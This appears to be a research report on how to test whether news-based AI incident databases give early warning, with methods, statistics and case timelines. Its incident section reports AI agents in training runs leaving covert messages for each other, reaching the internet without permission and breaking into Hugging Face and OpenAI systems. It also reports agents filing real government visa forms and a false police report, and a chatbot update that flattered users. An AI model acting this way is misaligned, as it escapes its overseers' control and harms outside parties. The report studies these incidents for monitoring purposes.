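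*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses the federal reports as its authoritative count of autonomous vehicle crashes, with 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. This increase does not show that the cars became more dangerous. Waymo alone announced that it had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, so it drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before. NHTSA also changed the reporting rules in June 2025 by adding the $1,000 threshold, so the two counts do not cover exactly the same kinds of crashes.

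Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles their cars drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the crash reports are valuable for noticing incidents but cannot show which system is safer without a model of exposure. NHTSA also warns that the data may not be representative, because some manufacturers' cars automatically transmit crash details, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

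The federal count also depends partly on the news. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, and NHTSA includes media reports in its definition of notice. If a local newspaper writes about a Level 2 crash that the manufacturer did not know about, the crash can enter the official data because of the article. A researcher would then credit the news with detecting an official crash early, even though the crash would not have been in the official data without the news. This should matter less for robotaxis, whose operators usually know about a crash almost immediately.

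### Matching individual crashes

Even a perfect comparison of monthly totals would not show whether AIID or AIM can give early warning. A monitor that picked up only one crash a year would still be useful if that crash was the first of a new and dangerous kind, even though its monthly totals would correlate very poorly with the official ones.

To measure early warning, researchers would have to match individual crashes and compare the dates of the first alert and the official report. They could then calculate sensitivity and lead time, as Barboza and colleagues did for bird flu. They could also check whether monitors find serious crashes more often than minor ones, which they cannot tell from totals alone.

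The federal data are poorly suited to measuring how early news reports appear. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day, so a lead of a few days would usually be impossible to detect. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential. Consumer Reports objects to this in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, arguing that the descriptions help researchers understand how a crash occurred. The descriptions would also help distinguish two crashes of the same model in the same city in the same month.

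California's older list gives exact dates and covers enough collisions to test AIID for cars under testing permits. It left out the Cruise dragging, but newer data should fill that gap. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), which took effect on 28 April 2026, companies must report collisions in both testing and commercial service, on a schedule that follows the federal one. They must report mileage every month for test cars and every quarter for cars in service. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck. A stuck robotaxi that blocks a street may attract a news story without causing a collision, so these reports could help researchers check AIM's hazards as well as its incidents.

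## Timelines of individual AI incidents: whether the news came first

There is no public list of official reports for AI harms other than car crashes that researchers could match one by one with news alerts. Researchers can still trace individual incidents to find out who knew first and whether any official body heard before the press.

Two of the five incidents below were first known to people inside a company, one to a family that went to court, one to a large number of users, and one to thousands of parents dealing with a tax office. All five are unusually well documented, mostly because they became famous. They therefore have the same weakness that SARS and COVID-19 have as evidence about disease monitors. They can show how the news gains or loses time, but not how often, and an incident that nobody noticed can't have a timeline.

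| Incident | Event | First public trace | First news story | First formal report | Earliest possible AIM entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 16–21 July 2026 | Notice to the EU, between 20 July and 8 September 2026 | 17–22 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's visa forms | May and August 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Notices to US agencies, early October 2026 | 10 October 2026 |
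| Death of Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT's flattery | 25 April 2025 | 25–27 April 2025 | By 28 April 2025 | None | About 29 April 2025 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | From 2013 | By August 2017 | Sustained coverage from 2018 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | AIM did not exist |

The dates in the last column are one day after the first news story, which is AIM's minimum delay, so the real entries may have appeared later. AIID also relies on the news, so neither database is likely to have listed any of these incidents before the first news story.

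### Incidents that began inside a company

The attack on Hugging Face followed two months of warning signs inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server meant for installing software. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages this way and reaching the internet without permission. When the same server had an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not realise how significant those messages were, and OpenAI restarted its tests after making repairs. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

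Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible in its first public statement, on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) appeared the same day. It mentions that OpenAI had described a separate escape by another model a day earlier. A monitor's software would have to avoid merging the two incidents.

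The public therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If someone at OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and checked the company's own tests, OpenAI could have found out up to four days sooner. That would have been useful, because the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's research systems until 19 July. But nobody had yet established whose agents they were, so a monitor could have passed on the warning but would not have known which company most needed it.

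The lead time over a formal report is harder to calculate. The attack fell below California's reporting threshold, so the only formal report to compare against is OpenAI's notice to the EU. OpenAI filed it between 20 July, the earliest it could have reported its part in the attack, and 8 September, when *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discussed it. The lead was therefore between 4 and 54 days from Hugging Face's disclosure, or between −1 and 49 days from OpenAI's. Journalists contributed little to this lead, since both companies detected the activity themselves and announced it.

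Some traces may have been public even earlier. Agents copied private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face and used ordinary websites for sharing text and code. But news monitors don't cover such sites, and anyone who found a file there would have had to work out that an escaped agent had posted it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. A different model sent the Philadelphia police an invented report of a homicide. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, attributes the visa forms to practice environments that had failed to load. Anthropic's staff found the activity when they reviewed transcripts of the tests. They notified officials in early October, and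 the company published its account on 9 October.

The State Department had held part of the evidence since May, but nobody had processed the forms, and an official who opened one might have seen only an incomplete application. At least 131 days passed between the first form and Anthropic's public account. Anthropic notified government agencies no later than it told the public, so the news did not come before the formal notice and may have come a few days after it.

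The press added some details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The New York Times identified the State Department and the Philadelphia police, according to Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). Such details would help a monitor record where an incident happened and whom it affected, but they don't make the warning earlier.

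Later coverage can also confuse the dates. EconoTimes published its article on 5 December, eight weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. AIM could list a story that late as a second incident, more than six months after the first form.

One company's disclosure often leads to others. Matias and Zhang write that after the attack on Hugging Face, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. ABC News was already tracking such announcements in September in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI flagged two of its new cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

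A chart of news stories would show a sudden rise in reports of misbehaving agents between July and October 2026. The agents may really have become harder to control that summer, but part of the rise must come from companies searching their old records. Dating each incident by when it happened would spread the incidents over a longer period, if the companies published those dates.

GovAI observes that the public has learned about recent incidents of this kind only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents broke into, and government evaluators. A news monitor can save officials from reading every company's blog, but it usually can't warn them before the company or its victim discloses the incident.

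### A death that became public through a court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone afterwards. They sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days after his death. The New York Times published a long article about the family the same day, so the news did not come before the formal record.

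OpenAI had part of the information much sooner. The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. But the company would not necessarily have learned of his death, and outsiders heard about the conversations only when the family went public.

The delay was even longer in an earlier case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died on 28 February 2024, and his mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI 237 days later, on 22 October.

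News coverage sometimes comes before a lawsuit. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself. He had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT on social media, and the Wall Street Journal drew on them for an article on 28 August. His mother's estate sued OpenAI on 11 December, 105 days after the article. Reporters could cover the conversations before the lawsuit because they were already public, whereas Adam Raine's were on a phone that his family had.

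Even a lead of 105 days is not equivalent to the lead times in studies of disease outbreaks, because it is measured to a lawsuit, which contains one side's allegations. The filing date shows when a claim entered the public record, not when anyone confirmed it. A court might take several years to confirm the claim, if it ever does, and many lawsuits settle without resolving it. Measuring to a judgment would lengthen the lead, as a later endpoint does with outbreaks.

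### Complaints from many users at once

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively praise and agree with its users. Users soon posted examples online. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on 27 April. Technology sites were covering it by 28 April, the day OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

News and social media are well suited to catching this kind of incident, because millions of people were using the same software, could see the problem themselves, and could show it to others with a screenshot. But there was very little time to gain. AIM could not have listed the story much before 29 April, and by then the withdrawal had already begun. A search of public posts, like the one for scheming, might have been a few days faster.

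OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May that, before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its other tests looked good. As with the messages that agents left on its server, someone inside the company had noticed something before the public did, but the company didn't act on it in time.

It is unclear when this incident began. Ars Technica reported complaints about ChatGPT's flattery on 21 April, four days before the update. An evaluator could treat that article as an early alert or as a correct report about an earlier version of the model. Shen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in outbreak detection, where a very early alert may concern a different outbreak.

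The update also may not count as an AI incident, because excessive praise is not a harm under the OECD's definition, although OpenAI acknowledged that it could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. If AIM's software had classed the update as a hazard or dropped it, anyone looking only at incidents would have missed one of the clearest examples of users noticing a problem with a chatbot.

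### Years before anyone mentioned the software

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal developed much more slowly. From 2013 the tax authority used software that scored applications by risk, and staff checked those with high scores. In 2014 officials also stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childcare agency. Parents knew immediately their money had stopped, but each family could see only its own case and often could not find out what it had supposedly done wrong.

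In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had treated parents unlawfully. The public did not learn of the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, months before sustained news coverage began. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair a national story from 2018.

An AI monitor would probably have been slower still, because the early stories were about officials treating parents harshly. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority described how the risk software had used applicants' nationality. Since AIM receives only stories with an AI tag, newspapers could cover a similar scandal today for two years before AIM recorded it. Earlier detection would require identifying harm from an automated decision before reporters knew that a computer was involved.

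Late coverage can still be valuable. Persistent reporting helped bring about a parliamentary inquiry, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The ombudsman's report three years earlier had not had that effect. This benefit is separate from early warning, and lead time does not measure it.

### When no formal report ever comes

Calculating a lead time requires a formal report. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users never had one because no reporting law covered it at the time, so its lead time is undefined rather than zero.

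Companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give some idea of how common this is. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention of it.

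| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language often related only loosely to what had happened. It matched both the technology and the type of harm for 84 of the 278 incidents, and only one of them for the other 194. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI, or of the 70 involving misinformation or other content, got more than general language.

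A second reviewer disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases, so Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as an upper bound. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no mentions that their search had missed. With a sample of only 40, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%, or roughly 20 more incidents, which would still leave about nine in ten with no specific mention.

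Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar figure in a larger sample, where companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents themselves (1.7%). Both studies draw on AIID, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

Neither result means that companies broke the law. In securities filings, a company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Few single incidents matter much to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, which accounts for 86 of the 307. Two of the incidents that did appear in filings were very expensive. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise.

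Two of the 42 most severe incidents had a specific or legal mention, compared with four of the 215 least severe. With only seven such mentions in total, the study could easily have missed a large difference between severity levels.

These filings are a poor substitute for a regulator's incident reports, but they show the problem with averaging lead times. If the news came an average of 200 days before the filing in the seven incidents with a mention, that figure would be correct for those seven but would not describe the other 300 incidents. It would also be a misleading measure of how early the news came, because lawsuits and large write-downs take months to reach a company's accounts. If the law had required a report within 15 days, the same articles might have had almost no lead.

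The median time to disclosure is undefined because far fewer than half of the incidents reached that point. The share of incidents with a formal report by a given time is more informative. In this study, 3 of the 307 incidents had a specific or legal mention within six months, and 7 had one within a year. Searching up to two years after each incident added none. A full year had not yet passed for 55 incidents, but leaving them out raises the one-year share only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

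The choice of incident date can also change which event appears to come first. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type began. When they used the date in the incident database instead of the date the harm began, 106 more incidents appeared to have followed a warning, because filings made between the two dates were now counted as earlier warnings.

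Counting incidents without a formal report as false alarms would be no better than leaving them out, and the same is true of unconfirmed outbreaks. If the filings were the reference standard, AIID's positive predictive value would be only 2.3%, even though most of the 300 incidents without a filing may well have happened as described.

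## Ways to test a monitor without case counts

Most methods of evaluating a monitor need a reference standard, and company filings mention too few AI incidents to serve as one. *An evaluation framework for comparing epidemic intelligence systems* (Arınık, Interdonato and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compare disease monitors for any disease or region, but it requires a gold-standard database, and no such database exists for most AI harms. Evaluators can still measure parts of a monitor's performance, though every method leaves something out, usually the harms that nobody reported.

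### Checking a sample of alerts

The simplest test is to draw a random sample of a monitor's alerts and investigate each one. If evaluators checked 200 of AIM's incidents and found that 150 were genuine, its positive predictive value would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. This test doesn't require a list of all AI harms, but it doesn't measure how many harms the monitor missed, so a monitor that raised one correct alert a year would score 100%.

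Checking a sample of rejected stories helps a little. AIM's software sorts about 1,000 AI news events a day and keeps about 30. Suppose evaluators read 500 of the rejected events and find two incidents. At that rate AIM would be missing about four incidents a day (0.4% of 970), although with only two examples the true number could be from less than one to about 14. The sample would be a better guide than the published classifier scores because it would have the same mix of stories as the real news. It still couldn't reveal harms that no journalist covered.

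Evaluators also need a rule for alerts that they can neither confirm nor rule out. One option is to put them in a separate category, as Arsevska and colleagues did with 14 of the 361 signals from HealthMap's news feeds. Five others were irrelevant, so the share of relevant signals is about 99% if all 14 were relevant and 95% if none were. Reporting both figures seems better than picking one.

The range can be much wider for some kinds of event. In *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza*, Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues (2023) read a year of English-language news about bird flu from PADI-web and HealthMap. PADI-web's articles described 230 events, 31 of which matched no official notification. Some may have been real outbreaks that a country never reported internationally, and others suspected cases that later tested negative.

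Almost half of PADI-web's events in wild birds were unofficial (13 of 29), compared with 8% in domestic birds (15 of 189). The authorities may investigate and report dead wild birds less often than dead poultry, so counting unofficial events as false could make PADI-web look less reliable on wild birds than it is. Similarly, an alert about psychological harm from AI is harder to confirm than one about a car crash, so comparing the shares of alerts confirmed might mostly show how easy each kind of harm is to prove.

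### Replaying known incidents

To test speed, evaluators could take a list of past incidents with known dates, feed the monitor archived news one day at a time and note when it first raised an alert about each incident. The archive would need to include all the other AI news from those days so that evaluators could also count false alarms.

Evaluators should test a monitor on news that was not in its training data. Arsevska and colleagues trained PADI-web on news from 2014 and 2015 and tested it on news from 2016. This separation is harder to maintain with language models because they are trained on so much text. A model trained in 2026 might flag an August 2025 article because Adam Raine's name appeared in months of later coverage, even if it would have ignored the article without that coverage. Evaluators could use an older model or remove the names, but removing names might not be enough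 for a famous case.

A monitor might also appear slow in a replay because the earliest story is no longer online. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had links to.

A bigger limitation is that the list contains only incidents that became known. If it comes from AIID, nearly every incident on it has already been in the news, which makes the test easy for a news monitor. Evaluators could make the test harder by drawing the list from another source, such as every US lawsuit filed in one year that alleges injury by a chatbot. They could then count how many of those cases the monitor had flagged before the lawsuit was filed. The list would still omit people who were harmed but never sued.

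Research on armed conflict suggests how much the choice of list matters. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that compared news-based data with other records. One found that international news had reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents initiated in Afghanistan in 2008. A monitor that detected every reported attack in a replay could still have missed more than two-thirds of all such attacks.

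### Overlap between two databases

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If half the fish in the second sample have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general formula for this method, called capture–recapture.

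Two incident databases can take the place of the two catches. Let N be the unknown total number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ the numbers in databases A and B, and m the number in both. If being in B makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be in A, then A should contain about the same share of B's incidents as of all incidents:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

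Suppose A contains 100 incidents, B contains 80, and 40 are in both. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200.

| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not in A | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |
| Total | 80 | 120 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |

The two databases contain 140 different incidents, and an estimated 60 more are missing from both. A's sensitivity would then be 50% and B's would be 40%. The estimated total of 200 has a 95% range of roughly 165 to 230 from chance alone.

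HRDAG (2015), a group that applies statistics to human rights abuses, uses the same approach to estimate the number of undocumented killings. It lists two standard assumptions, both of which AI databases violate. The first is that the lists are independent, but according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. The second is that every incident has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built from media coverage contain too many incidents involving large, English-speaking companies, and those incidents are likely to be in both databases.

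Suppose journalists covered 200 incidents, 50 of them famous and 150 obscure. Database A records 40 of the famous ones and 60 of the obscure ones, and database B records 40 of each. If the databases choose independently within each group, they will share about 32 famous incidents and 16 obscure ones. The overlap is then 48 instead of 40, and the estimate falls to 8,000/48, or about 167.

Even a perfect estimate would be 200, the number of incidents that journalists covered. If another 1,000 harms never reached the news, they would be in neither database and would not change the overlap.

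Other errors raise the estimate. If evaluators failed to notice that ten pairs of entries described the same incident, they would count an overlap of 30 and estimate a total of 267. This could easily happen with AIM, which sometimes splits one incident into several entries with different titles.

The bird flu study allows a rare check of the method against an official total, although the researchers did not do this calculation. PADI-web detected 199 official outbreaks and HealthMap detected 60, including 33 that both detected. The estimated total is 199 × 60 / 33, or about 362, which is close to the 351 outbreaks that countries had notified. But with an overlap of only 33, chance could have put the estimate anywhere from about 285 to 430. For wild birds alone, the same calculation gives 24 outbreaks when there were 34. The test also favoured the method because it included only outbreaks that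 governments had announced, so both systems had a chance to find every one.

In other cases the overlap is useless because one dataset already contains the others. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to estimate the number of missing aviation accidents by comparing a new dataset with two older ones. The researchers dropped the plan because the new dataset included both older ones. They write that statistical modelling of the dependence between the datasets could not have fixed this. Anyone comparing AI databases should first check whether one copies entries from the other.

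More lists can help where the dependence is weaker. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, studied 1,562 recorded incidents in which migrants died between 2014 and 2025. They sorted the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for links between these, such as journalists repeating a government press release. They estimate that there were between 2,200 and 2,591 deadly incidents, so the records include about 60% to 71% of them. Small incidents were the most likely to be missing.

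The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a similar proposal for correcting data on political events. For AI, researchers could treat news stories, court filings, company disclosures and users' posts as four lists. But Zens and Sigman had to rely on one organisation's notes of who had reported each incident, and a source could have reported an incident without appearing in those notes. AIID would have the same weakness, because its editors may not attach every report of an incident. Researchers would also miss any incident that had no chance of appearing on any list, however many lists they used.

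### Results that stay the same under different settings

When researchers have nothing to compare a result with, they often check whether it holds when they change their method. Abraham and colleagues did this with AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They wanted to know when deepfakes had become a bigger problem than the growth in tools and publicity would explain.

They had no figures on how many people make deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight free programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Users can give a program a star, and the researchers counted the stars but gave old ones less weight. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention. Their model for the expected number of incidents in month t was:

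log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

They measured risk as the difference between the actual and expected numbers on a logarithmic scale, then used an algorithm to find months when average risk changed. It found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that the danger had increased about a year before the counts showed it.

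They then changed how quickly old stars lost weight, how variable they assumed the counts to be, how readily the algorithm added another change, and how high risk had to be to count as elevated. They report a lasting move from low to high risk across the ranges they consider plausible, and call the result robust enough to inform decisions. The date was less stable:

| Setting | Start of the higher level |
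|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months | September 2021 |
| Algorithm adds changes more readily | January 2023 |

The main analysis also used 24 months, so two runs with the same weighting of stars differ by half a year. This is less surprising given that AIID averaged only 0.7 deepfake incidents a month between October 2021 and December 2022.

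With the last setting, the rise did not clearly last either. In February 2025, risk returned almost to its average even though incidents peaked at 13.2 a month, because the programs had gained so many stars that the model predicted more incidents. Abraham and colleagues do not settle whether the actual danger had fallen.

They explain the March 2022 date by linking it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but their own list of programs describes Roop as the tool behind a surge in 2023.

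Even a completely stable date would not prove that deepfakes became more dangerous at that time, because all the settings used AIID's reports, GitHub stars and Google searches. If AIID's contributors had started to look harder for deepfakes in 2022, every version of the analysis could have found a rise. The researchers acknowledge that adjusting for Google searches cannot fully separate an increase in deepfakes from an increase in contributors' vigilance. They also never replaced GitHub stars with a different measure of exposure, such as the number of customers of commercial voice-cloning services. When they tested a similar method on self-driving cars in California, it agreed with the official record barely more often than chance.

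A more revealing check would run the same analysis on a kind of AI incident that had no reason to become more common in 2022. If the number of recorded incidents rose at the same time, the cause would probably be a change in AIID or in news coverage. Repeating the deepfake analysis with police fraud reports would be better still, because those do not depend on journalists.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

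Another approach is to estimate the amount of harm without counting news stories, then check whether the monitor shows a similar trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha and colleagues) starts with a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" It then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and compares how much each grew.

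They grade the evidence in four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of indirect figures, expert judgement, and no estimate. They abstain if experts cannot agree or if the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100. They sort the trends they can estimate into four categories. "Escalating" means that harm per use is rising while exposure is stable or growing, and "Mitigating" means that exposure is growing while harm per use is not. "Concentrating" is for cases where exposure is falling, and "Receding" is for cases where it is falling or flat.

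Their main example is the yearly number of US conversations about self-harm in which a chatbot responds harmfully. They found no direct count, so they combined several figures. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users in the United States.

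OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all chatbots and both years. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that about 60% of the replies in these conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
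| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Harmful conversations increased, but relevant conversations increased faster, so the researchers classified the trend as Mitigating. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew many random values from those ranges. The trend was Mitigating in 58.6% of the draws, Escalating in 9.8% and Unclassifiable in 31.6%.

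Sampling from the stated ranges alone gives about 82% for Mitigating and 14% for Escalating, so the classifier must add some weight to Unclassifiable in another way. With or without that weight, Mitigating comes out about six times as likely as Escalating. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, Mitigating would be only about three times as likely.

The calculation depends more on OpenAI than those percentages suggest. The researchers estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad replies, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones just gives back the share of bad replies. The conclusion that chatbots became safer therefore depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models, and errors in the number of users have almost no effect on it. OpenAI ran those tests on difficult conversations, so 60% is probably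 too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots, including the companion chatbots popular with teenagers, improved at the same pace.

These estimates can still help test the monitors. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose almost tenfold in AIM and sixfold in AIID, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7. The news may have exaggerated the trend, but it mostly covers deaths and lawsuits, which could have grown at a different rate from harmful conversations.

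The option to abstain is one of the framework's strengths. Its software does not report a trend in database entries if either period has fewer than three full matches. AIID had only two for 2024, so under this rule the sixfold rise would not count as evidence of a trend. The researchers also declined to classify deepfake scams, whereas Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfakes in general had become a persistent problem. The two teams, which shared three members, asked somewhat different questions, but the contrast shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on whether the method allows "we can't tell" as an answer.

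*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes another attempt to compare incidents with use, this one for insurers. It combines AIID with figures such as the number of accounts Anthropic has banned. A company that hires more people to look for abuse will ban more accounts, even if abuse has not increased. The researchers also suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If they are right, comparing one year with another won't cancel out the underreporting, and AI will appear to be getting safer faster than it is.

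### How drug regulators and conflict researchers handle missing reports

Drug regulators have long worked without a full count of side effects, because doctors and patients report only some of them. One common method compares proportions within those reports. If 20 of the 400 reports about a drug mention liver damage (5%), compared with 1% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. Regulators would treat that as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the drug is five times as dangerous.

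The same calculation would work with AIID. If 12% of the incidents involving one chatbot concerned self-harm, compared with 4% for other chatbots, the ratio would be 3. This wouldn't require knowing how many people used each chatbot, and more coverage of every kind of incident wouldn't raise a chatbot's ratio. But a widely reported lawsuit about self-harm could raise the ratio without any change in the chatbot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists drug-safety registries as a form of direct measurement, its strongest tier. That seems too high for records that depend on people choosing to report.

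Vesco and colleagues asked the staff who record deaths for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a database drawn from news and other reports, how much was missing from their data. The staff's answers implied that an event with one recorded death had killed about two people on average, and an event with 100 recorded deaths about 130. AIID's editors could give similar estimates, such as how many people a typical entry about fraud represents. But Vesco and colleagues corrected only the number of deaths in known events and did not try to estimate how many events were missing. The staff were also judging their own work, and their answers are hard to check.

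### Scoring alerts after time has passed

Evaluators who look back at famous incidents can nearly always find an early warning, so finding one is weak evidence that a monitor works. They can instead store each alert when it appears, decide then what would confirm it, and check later. For example, they might count an alert as confirmed if a court, regulator or company publishes a record of the harm within a year.

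Arsevska and colleagues came close to this when they followed up HealthMap's warnings about African swine fever in unaffected areas and found that three out of four came true. The disease was already spreading in Eastern Europe, which made such warnings more likely to come true. A fair test would compare HealthMap with a simple rule, such as predicting an outbreak in every area next to an infected one.

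If a monitor attaches a probability to each alert, evaluators can also check whether those probabilities are accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For an alert with a probability of 80%, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

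This method still depends on somebody eventually recording the harm. It can also count an alert as confirmed when a regulator opened an investigation only because of that alert. That would be a success for the monitor, but evaluators should record it separately, because the investigation would not be independent evidence of how often the monitor is right.

### A test that someone could run

Evaluators could test whether AIM flags deaths, injuries and financial losses linked to chatbots and AI agents in the United States before any formal record of them appears. They should publish their plan before they begin.

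An alert is the first AIM entry that is labeled "incident" and identifies both the product and the harm. Evaluators would save AIM's new entries every day, because the OECD sometimes relabels old ones. They would also save each day's results from a basic keyword search of the news. If AIM did no better than the keyword search, its more complicated software would add little.

The outcome is the earliest court complaint, regulator's notice, coroner's finding or company disclosure about the same event. A separate team would collect these documents without looking at AIM. The team would record a complaint as a formal report of an alleged harm, not as proof that the harm occurred.

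Two people would independently decide whether each alert and record describe the same event, without seeing the dates. They would also check a random sample of 400 alerts and mark each as confirmed, contradicted or unresolved. A third person would settle disagreements, and the evaluators would publish how often the first two agreed. They would calculate the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, twice, counting the unresolved alerts first as right and then as wrong.

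Evaluators would collect alerts and formal records for a year and follow each alert for another year. Six months of follow-up would be too short, because the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death came 237 days after he died. With 100 formal records, the share that AIM had flagged early would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A test limited to self-harm would need more than 30 years to reach 100 cases, because AIM had only three separate cases linked to chatbots in 2025. If the OECD changed AIM's software during the test, the evaluators would report the results before and after the change separately.

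**Error costs.** Whoever plans to use the alerts should decide beforehand how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more incident early. Suppose that checking a false alarm takes an hour, and that a regulator considers a missed incident as bad as 50 wasted hours. Two invented monitors face the same 100 incidents:

| | Incidents flagged early | Incidents missed or late | False alarms | Total cost in hours |
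|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monitor | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 × 50 + 1,000 = 3,000 |
| Sensitive monitor | 80 | 20 | 3,000 | 20 × 50 + 3,000 = 4,000 |

The cautious monitor is better for this regulator. The sensitive one catches 20 more incidents but raises 2,000 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing an incident is worse than wasting 100 hours. A regulator might well think so for deaths, but probably not for small financial losses, so the evaluators should make this comparison separately for each kind of harm.
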